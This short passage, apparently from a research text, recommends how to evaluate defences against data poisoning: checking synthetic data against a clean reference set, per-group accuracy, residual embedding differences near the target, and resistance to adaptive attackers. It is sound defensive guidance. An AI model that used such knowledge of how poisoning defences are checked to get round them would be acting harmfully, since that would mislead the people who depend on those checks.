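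Researchers should compare synthetic data with a dataset that the attacker could not have altered, even if that dataset is small. They should check how often pairs of features occur together, and report accuracy separately for each group of people and each important outcome. An evaluation of a defence should also report how well the repaired model works on ordinary inputs, how far embeddings near the target still differ from clean ones, and how well the defence works against an attacker who knows about it.
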